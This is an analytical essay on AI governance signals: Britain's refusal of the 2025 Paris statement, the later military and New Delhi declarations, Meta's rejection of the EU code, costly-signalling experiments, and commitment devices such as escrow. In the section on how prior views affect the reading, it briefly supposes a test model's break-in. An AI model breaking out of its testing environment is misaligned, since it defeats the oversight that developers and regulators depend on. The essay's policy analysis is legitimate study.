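The British complaint about national security had some basis. The Bletchley declaration, which the UK had led, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and the Paris text mentioned neither. But according to a note reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, in line with previous summits. The UK had hosted the first of those summits, so it had little reason to criticize France for leaving out military AI.

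Three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

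The new name and the government's announcement fit both the official explanation for the refusal and the theory that Britain was following Washington. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech," two of Vance's main complaints about AI policy.

The institute's work may not have changed with its name. Kyle said that the work "won't change," according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in remarks quoted by Sims that it had concentrated on security from the start. Its budget is better evidence than its name of the government's concern about AI risks, because an indifferent government would have had little reason to keep paying. The institute began in 2023 with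 £100 million of public money and later received about £66 million a year, more than most signatories of the Paris statement spend on testing advanced models.

Legislation is a harder test, because it imposes costs on companies that the government wants to attract. The government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but two weeks after the Paris summit the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. Twycross's letter five months later still said that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation."

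By the autumn of 2026 that ambition had not become law. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" as it announced new protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The following month, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British protections in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among other gaps, Britain had no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to stop dangerous development.

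The missing bill is evidence, though not conclusive, against the official explanation, because a government that rejected a text as too weak on security might be expected to write stronger rules itself. But the bill was already late before the Paris summit, and a dispute over copyright and AI made any legislation harder to pass. The government may also have believed that a well-funded institute with voluntary access to models would do more good than a law that American companies resisted.

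That approach left Britain dependent on the companies and on Washington. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the institute had resumed testing advanced models after the United States had blocked its access. Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris text, but this evidently had not guaranteed access. A company or a foreign government loses little by withdrawing voluntary access, whereas a legal duty on anyone selling models in Britain would at least have given the institute something to enforce.

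### Two declarations in February 2026

Two declarations made a year after Paris help to separate the motives for refusing to sign. Early in February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but Reuters reported that only 35 of them backed its declaration on responsible use. The UK, France and Germany backed it, while the United States and China did not. Later that month the United States, the UK and China all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

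| Country | Paris statement, February 2025 | Military AI declaration, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | Did not back it | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Refused | Backed it | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Did not back it | Endorsed |
| France | Signed | Backed it | Endorsed |

China signed the two broad civil texts but not the military one, which dealt more directly with things its armed forces might want to do. This fits the pattern among AI companies, which were more willing to publish documents than to keep a promise to pause.

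Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the New Delhi declaration as non-binding and the summit as thin on binding commitments. The same was true in Paris, so the absence of legal force cannot explain why the United States and the UK treated the two texts differently. The wording might. The final text, on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), can be compared with the Paris statement:

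| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" AI | Both words appear repeatedly | Neither appears |
| Human rights and gender equality | Both mentioned | Neither mentioned |
| International governance of AI | A stated priority, with support for UN processes | The word "governance" does not appear |
| Safety | Praise for earlier safety summits | The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear |
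| Security | A few words in a list | A short section of its own |
| "Voluntary" | Once | Ten times |
| National sovereignty | Not mentioned | Respect for it promised |

The comparison strongly suggests that wording mattered to the United States. The new text dropped the phrases that American officials reportedly disliked and emphasized sovereignty and voluntary action. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing a text that did not mention governance was consistent with that position. The administration objected to the words because of what they implied about policy, so wording and policy are not really separate motives here.

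The British endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons ministers gave in 2025. They had complained that the Paris text was unclear about global governance, and the New Delhi text leaves governance out. They had also wanted the Paris text to address harder questions about national security. The New Delhi section on security calls security important and favors "industry-led voluntary measures," but it addresses none of those questions.

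Suppose an observer was 50% confident that the official explanation was the main reason for the refusal. If a government with that motive had a 20% chance of endorsing the New Delhi text, and one with some other motive had a 90% chance, the endorsement would lower the observer's confidence to about 18%. The 20% may be too low, because by 2026 the UK may have given up hope of a stronger text, and refusing again would have left it isolated once the United States had signed. If that chance were 50%, the endorsement would still lower the observer's confidence to about 36%.

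The British endorsement of New Delhi also fits the theory that the UK was following Washington, but the military declaration does not, since Britain backed a text that the United States had refused only two weeks earlier. The evidence on the British motive is mixed:

| UK conduct | Opposed regulation | Wanted more on security | Followed Washington | Disliked some wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity | Neutral | Fits | Fits poorly | Neutral |
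| Kept funding the AI Security Institute | Neutral | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| Passed no law on advanced AI by November 2026 | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Neutral |
| Backed the military AI declaration | Neutral | Fits | Fits poorly | Neutral |
| Endorsed the New Delhi declaration | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

Nothing in the table counts against dislike of some wording as a motive, but mainly because ministers never identified the wording, so almost any conduct would fit. The sustainability agreement does make it unlikely that the word "sustainable" was the problem.

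The most plausible explanation combines several motives. The British government cared about AI security and spent money on it, but did not want to regulate American companies. The Paris text offered little on security, so Britain had little to lose by siding with Washington, whereas the military declaration dealt with a subject it cared about more. If this explanation is right, the refusal was good evidence that Britain would be slow to legislate, but poor evidence that it had stopped caring about dangerous AI.

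### Whether the signatories did more

Some governments behave well without signing. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons divides governments into sincere ratifiers, which join a treaty intending to comply; strategic ratifiers, which join for the benefits without intending to comply; and false negatives, which share a treaty's aims but do not ratify it. Observers who judge a false negative by its missing signature will underestimate its commitment to those aims.

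False negatives, governments that support a treaty but don't ratify it, are often held back by domestic institutions. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a federal government may hesitate to accept duties that its states would have to carry out. Neither obstacle applied in Paris, where a minister or president could simply have signed, so a missing signature there is better evidence of a government's wishes than a failure to ratify a treaty. Governments can still have diplomatic reasons not to sign, such as the UK's wish to stay on good terms with Washington.

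The UK resembles a false negative on safety testing, because it helped found the international effort to test advanced models and most of the 58 countries that signed have no institute comparable to its own. But the Paris text required so little that nearly any government could have complied. The UK looks less like a false negative when judged by its own promise to pass a law.

The signatories' records vary so much that signing predicted little about a country's AI policy. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but its parliament had passed it before the Paris summit. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties. Australia abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act. China required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, in keeping with the controls on online information it had been building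 for years.

The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, but some of the most demanding new duties on AI developers came from its states. California and New York both enacted laws on advanced models in 2025, while the federal government was trying to discourage state regulation. Whether a country signs a declaration is a poor guide to how it regulates AI when its levels of government disagree.

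The signatories also differed less from the refusers than the quarrel in Paris suggested. CSIS noted that President Macron used the summit to shift attention from risk to opportunity, and that France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. It concluded that Vance clearly agreed with this shift. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital argued in Computer Weekly that the institutions and money announced in Paris mattered far more than the communiqué. Observers could learn more from which governments paid into the public-interest AI platform than from which ones signed.

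### Meta and the EU's code of practice

Refusals are easier to interpret when a signature has consequences. In July 2025 the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers could sign to show they were meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories could expect simpler supervision, but they accepted detailed commitments on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. Meta announced it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

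After refusing to sign the code, Meta still had to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, and the Commission indicated that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. Meta therefore accepted a regulatory burden by refusing, whereas the United States and the UK faced no formal consequence for refusing to sign the Paris declaration.

Legal consequences make both signing and refusing more informative. Suppose that 80% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones would sign a code with legal consequences. A signature would raise an observer's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to about 62%, and a refusal would lower it to about 29%. For the pledge without legal consequences, the figures were 51% and 33%.

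These figures depend on the assumption that carelessness is the main reason to refuse, and there is some reason to doubt that. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Meta, which refused to sign the code, scored well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all signed, but above Mistral, which also signed. xAI scored about half as much as Meta and signed only the chapter on safety and security, criticizing the rest, particularly the rules on copyright.

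xAI's partial signature shows which parts of the code it objected to, whereas Meta's blanket refusal could reflect its view of the copyright rules, the safety rules or European regulation in general. The UK left observers with the same uncertainty when it declined to name the words it disliked. Neither case establishes that the refuser was careless about safety, and xAI's poor score is a warning against reading its signature on the safety chapter as proof of care.

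Meta had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, which carried no legal consequences, and later weakened its promise to pause. A company that does not take voluntary promises seriously would sign those pledges and refuse the EU code, but so might a company that sincerely supports safety work and distrusts European regulators. Meta's refusal is strong evidence that it did not want the Commission to enforce its promises, and weaker evidence about how carefully it would build its models.

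## Why a costly signal can be misread or go out of date

Meta accepted extra regulatory work by refusing to sign the European code, yet observers could not tell which part of the code it objected to. Costly acts of restraint can be ambiguous in the same way. Signaling theory assumes that receivers notice a cost, know roughly how large it is and ask what kind of sender would accept it. Experiments, most of them about threats of war, suggest that people often don't do all of this. Even when people read a signal correctly, it shows only what the sender was like when it sent the signal.

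### How receivers respond to costs

A government that mobilizes troops usually also makes speeches and calls allies, so historians can't easily isolate the effect of the money it spends. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) avoids this problem with three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning a stronger motive to stand firm. These senders sank costs more often, as the theory predicts, but the receivers did not give way as the senders had expected.

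A receiver can believe a signal and still not act on it. In the earlier licensing example, the regulator imposes licensing if it thinks the chance that a developer is reckless is above 20%. A costly signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would lower that chance from 50% to 25%. The regulator would trust the developer more but still impose licensing, so the developer would gain nothing from its sacrifice.

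Such disappointments can discourage restraint. In the earlier example of withholding a model, the careful company lost 2 on balance by waiting, but it waited because it expected goodwill worth 4. If the goodwill turns out to be worth only 1, the company has no reason to hold back its next model. Small sacrifices are especially likely to earn less goodwill than expected, since in Quek's later survey sunk costs made a threat more believable only when they were high.

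People seem to understand tied hands better. Some historians doubt that Khrushchev gave much thought to how backing down in the Cuban missile crisis would hurt Kennedy at home. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* tested whether ordinary people would consider this kind of harm to a foreign leader. In October 2025, 1,404 American adults read about a hypothetical crisis in 2035 over an American military base. Half read that a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and the rest read that the leader made no threat and did nothing. Those who read about the empty threat were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people approved of him.

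The experiment also varied whether the leader was elected or a dictator. Theorists have often expected backing down to hurt elected leaders more, because voters can remove them. Participants saw almost no difference: the empty threat lowered perceived approval by 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship. They may have been right, since some dictators answer to powerful supporters, or they may have noticed that a penalty existed without judging its size. Observers of AI companies could make that mistake by assuming that a broken promise would hurt a company with a controlling founder as much as one whose shareholders could replace its chief executive.

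A costly signal can also win trust that the sender has not earned. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) compared promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not believe that the laborious promises were more reliable. A very long safety report might impress readers in the same way, whether or not the company is careful.

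### How prior views affect the reading

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied reassurance, which is closer than threats to what AI companies offer. It reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The people who had needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

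Different starting points can't produce this result unless observers also disagree about how strong the signal is as evidence. Suppose one observer is 80% confident that a sender is sincere and another is 20% confident. If both assign the signal a likelihood ratio of 3, their confidence rises to about 92% and 43%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 49. If the first observer still assigns a ratio of 3 but the second assigns a ratio of 1, the second stays at 20% and the gap widens to 72 points.

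Kertzer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and dismiss the rest. But a skeptic may have a sound reason for a ratio of 1. If Iran wanted only to buy time, it might have accepted the same limits, just as the aggressive state in Patell and Guest's game takes any costly step that a restrained one would. One way to tell bias from sound reasoning is to ask skeptics beforehand what would change their minds. Those who name an act and then dismiss it when it happens were probably not weighing the evidence.

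Experience does not seem to remove these differences. In the survey of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that leaders varied considerably in how credible they considered a signal. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the variation, but their military or political experience did not. AI companies therefore can't assume that experienced officials will agree about what a delayed release means.

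Reassurance may also face a stricter standard than threats if people give bad news more weight than good, a tendency called negativity bias. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of this bias among Americans, found that people believed costly signals only under certain conditions. According to the study, most earlier experiments had tested threats and few had tested reassurance. Negativity bias can be reasonable, since people who wrongly trust an enemy usually lose more than people who wrongly fear one. If observers of AI companies share this bias, one break-in by a test model may outweigh months of restraint.

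Companies and governments may also judge costs differently. A six-week delay is a serious loss to a developer in a close race, but an official used to buying equipment over a decade may hardly notice it. CSET warns that officials can misinterpret signals if they lack the context to assess a technology, and recommends rehearsing signals in simulations and in dialogues with allies and rivals. It also notes that several signals sent together can contradict each other. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms and withdrew its pledge to pause, so observers could find evidence for conflicting views of the company.

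### Why companies ask for regulation

When a large AI company calls for binding rules, some people hear a warning from those who know the technology best. If the company is worried about accidents but would fall behind by slowing down alone, it would want a rule that slowed everyone. Others see an attempt to burden smaller rivals. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is about the same whatever a company's size. If that cost is $30 million a year, a developer with revenue of $30 billion pays 0.1% of its revenue, and one with revenue of $150 million pays 20%. The larger company might support the law even if it didn't care about safety.

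The newsletter AI Central takes the second view of the September 2026 White House accord. It notes that the accord asks for less than Anthropic and OpenAI had been demanding, and argues that its value to them lies in one line saying the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. If that happened, the six signatories would already have written the rules and be ready to comply, while smaller developers and those that publish their model weights would have to build the necessary departments from scratch. According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also called the companies' safety campaign a moat, meaning a barrier against competitors.

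AI Central overstates its case when it claims that every signatory already had all the controls in the accord, because the White House later gave the companies until the end of December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors. Signing a weak text also doesn't prove that a company has stopped wanting a strong one. The argument that codification would favor the signatories is more persuasive, because a company has an interest in turning its existing practices into law.

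Both motives can be present in the same company, and neither settles whether a rule is good. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* cautions against treating signals as purely strategic, because questioning what a signal means then becomes an accusation of bad faith. Observers can avoid that argument by looking at which rules a company supports:

| What to look at | Favors concern about safety | Favors burdening rivals |
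|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The largest developers, including the company itself | Every developer, however small |
| What compliance costs the company | A delay to its best model, or a sum that grows with revenue | A fixed sum, or something it already does |
| Model weights | Limits on any model that fails a shared test | Limits only on publishing weights, from a company that never publishes them |
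| Changes to the bill | It still supports the bill after legislators exempt small firms | It loses interest once they do |
| Private lobbying | It asks for the same rules as in public | It asks for lighter penalties on itself |

By the first test, Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 fits the burden theory poorly, because the law targets the largest developers and spares the small firms that Anthropic would supposedly want to hurt. By the second test, the endorsement doesn't show much concern either, since Anthropic said it already followed the practices the law requires. AI Central reports that OpenAI has reversed its opposition to California safety bills. The reversal would be stronger evidence of concern if OpenAI also accepted liability of the kind in SB 1047, which it had opposed.

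The rivals that matter may be other leading developers rather than small firms. A general halt to large training runs would burden every leading developer, but it would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. A rule that applied only above the current frontier would burden the leader more, because the leader would reach the threshold first and be held back while the others caught up. In November, Amodei proposed that a company wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, which is closer to this kind of rule. If Anthropic expects to be the first to build such a model, its support for the wait is better evidence of concern than a call for a general halt would be.

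### When the people behind a promise change

A receiver can read a signal correctly and still be wrong about the sender later, because the sender can change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Signaling models usually assume that an actor's type is fixed, but new people take office, and the same people may come to want different things. In particular, rivals may expect a government to become more aggressive as it gets closer to overwhelming power.

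In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained state turns aggressive with probability *p* between making its promise and gaining its advantage. A rival that trusts it risks exploitation, while a rival that attacks pays the cost of war. Trust is worthwhile only if

*p* × loss from exploitation ≤ cost of war

With a loss of 50 and a licensing cost of 10, the regulator should trust the promise only if *p*, the chance that the developer is reckless, is no more than 20%. Suppose the regulator is certain that a developer is careful today, but thinks there is a 7% chance each year that new leaders will make it reckless. The chance of recklessness is just under 20% after three years and about 25% after four. The regulator should therefore trust the promise for three years but not for a fourth, even if it has received no bad news.

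A penalty large enough to stop even a reckless developer would still work after this change, because new leaders would face it too. Type shift is therefore most dangerous for promises that rest on the character of the people who made them. It also weakens penalties set with those people in mind, since their successors may see more to gain from breaking the promise.

The United States refused to sign in Paris after a change of president, so foreign governments had not necessarily misjudged the Biden administration. In Britain, a Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and a Labour government declined to sign in Paris, but the safety institute that the Conservatives founded kept its staff and funding under Labour. An organization with a budget can survive a change of government more easily than a diplomatic position can, though any later government may cut the budget.

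Companies can change just as quickly. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. The two scientists in charge of the superalignment team left the following May. Anyone who had trusted OpenAI's computing promise because of those scientists or that board then had to reconsider it.

A change of ownership may matter less or more than it appears to. xAI signed the Seoul commitments as a separate company and is now part of SpaceX, but Elon Musk controlled it before and still does. The stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered could matter more, even if no executive left, because new shareholders who had made no such commitments could press for faster releases.

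### When the gain outgrows the penalty

A promise can also fail because of the power shift mentioned earlier, even if the same people stay in charge and keep the same values. The problem is milder for a fast-growing company than for a state that AI has made dominant.

Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue promises to delay dangerous models, and the fine for breaking the promise is $600 million. Breaking it would bring in 10% of a year's revenue, and revenue triples every year.

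| Time since the promise | Annual revenue | Gain from breaking it | Fixed fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $1 billion | $100 million | $600 million | Keep it |
| 1 year | $3 billion | $300 million | $600 million | Keep it |
| 2 years | $9 billion | $900 million | $600 million | Break it |
| 3 years | $27 billion | $2.7 billion | $600 million | Break it |

The fine stops working after about 20 months, or after one year if the company has only a 50% chance of paying it. Doubling the fine would delay this by less than eight months, because revenue doubles in that time.

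A fine set as a share of revenue would grow with the company. A fine of 12% of revenue would exceed the gain in every row of the table, but the European maximum of 3% would not exceed it in any. Even 12% may not stay high enough. If the race tightened so that an early release could win most of the market, breaking the promise might be worth 40% of revenue instead of 10%.

The reputational penalty for breaking a commitment can also change as a company grows. A larger company has more customers to lose, but those customers may have fewer alternatives and so be less likely to leave.

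A shorter promise may be more credible than a permanent one. The company in the table could credibly promise to hold back for 18 months if the fine was certain. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a state's rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up.

### Commitments that outlast the people who made them

President Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI by himself, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute. A statute therefore protects against type shift better than an order or a company policy does, but its wording can become obsolete. Patell and Guest give the example of a 2014 bill, never enacted, that would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. The bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack that AI-designed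 weapons carried out in an afternoon without soldiers.

Another option is escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. It is an extreme form of the reducible cost described earlier. New leaders inherit the deposit and would lose it by breaking the promise, so escrow also helps with type shift. The agreement can address the power shift by requiring a larger deposit as the owner grows. In the table's example, a deposit of 12% of annual revenue would rise from $120 million to $3.24 billion over three years. If the company stopped adding to it, observers would have a warning before any dangerous release.

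The deposit costs honest companies money too. If the company could have earned 10% a year on the funds, escrow costs it 1.2% of its revenue every year that it keeps its word. Patell and Guest identify three further difficulties for states:

- **When to return the deposit.** If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then. One answer is to deposit something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips that sit in another country and that the owner operates remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach.
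- **How much to ask for.** A sum large enough to deter a dominant state may be politically impossible, and AI could make any affordable sum trivial. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.
- **Whether the owner could take it back.** A state with overwhelming military power might seize the deposit. It would have to do so while attacking its rival, before the holder could destroy it.

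A regulator should worry less about theft, since courts can protect a company's deposit. It would be harder to decide whether the company had broken its promise, which would again require an outsider with access to the evidence. Patell and Guest consider escrow between states speculative and very unlikely under present conditions.

A penalty can also take effect automatically. The Iran deal included a "snapback" clause: if a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025, ten years after the deal, when all three had different leaders. Patell and Guest cite the clause as a precedent for systems that would automatically lock or degrade a state's weapons or data centers if it struck first. Such a system would be hard for a new leader to stop, but it would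 also be hard to stop after a false alarm, which an enemy might try to cause.

Engineers could instead build the limit into the technology, for example by designing weapons that can fire only after an attack. The limit would hold whoever was in charge, but it would not stop anyone from building another weapon without it. Promises about AI models have the same weakness, because a developer that trains one model to refuse dangerous requests can leave that training out of the next.

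Rights that belong to outsiders can survive a change of leadership too. If a company promises its customers in a contract that it will submit to yearly inspections, they can usually enforce the promise against new managers or owners. But customers may not want to sue a supplier they depend on, and they may trade the right away for a lower price. Anthropic gave a similar role to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, by giving it the power to choose a majority of the company's board. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

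Any commitment that is hard to undo is also hard to correct. Patell and Guest warn that technology that can lock in good principles could also lock in bad ones. A company might reasonably want to change a safety threshold after learning that it measured the wrong thing. One compromise would let the company tighten its rules on its own but require an outsider's consent to loosen them. The outsider would still have to judge whether a change loosened the rules, since a company could replace an old test with an easier one and call it an improvement.
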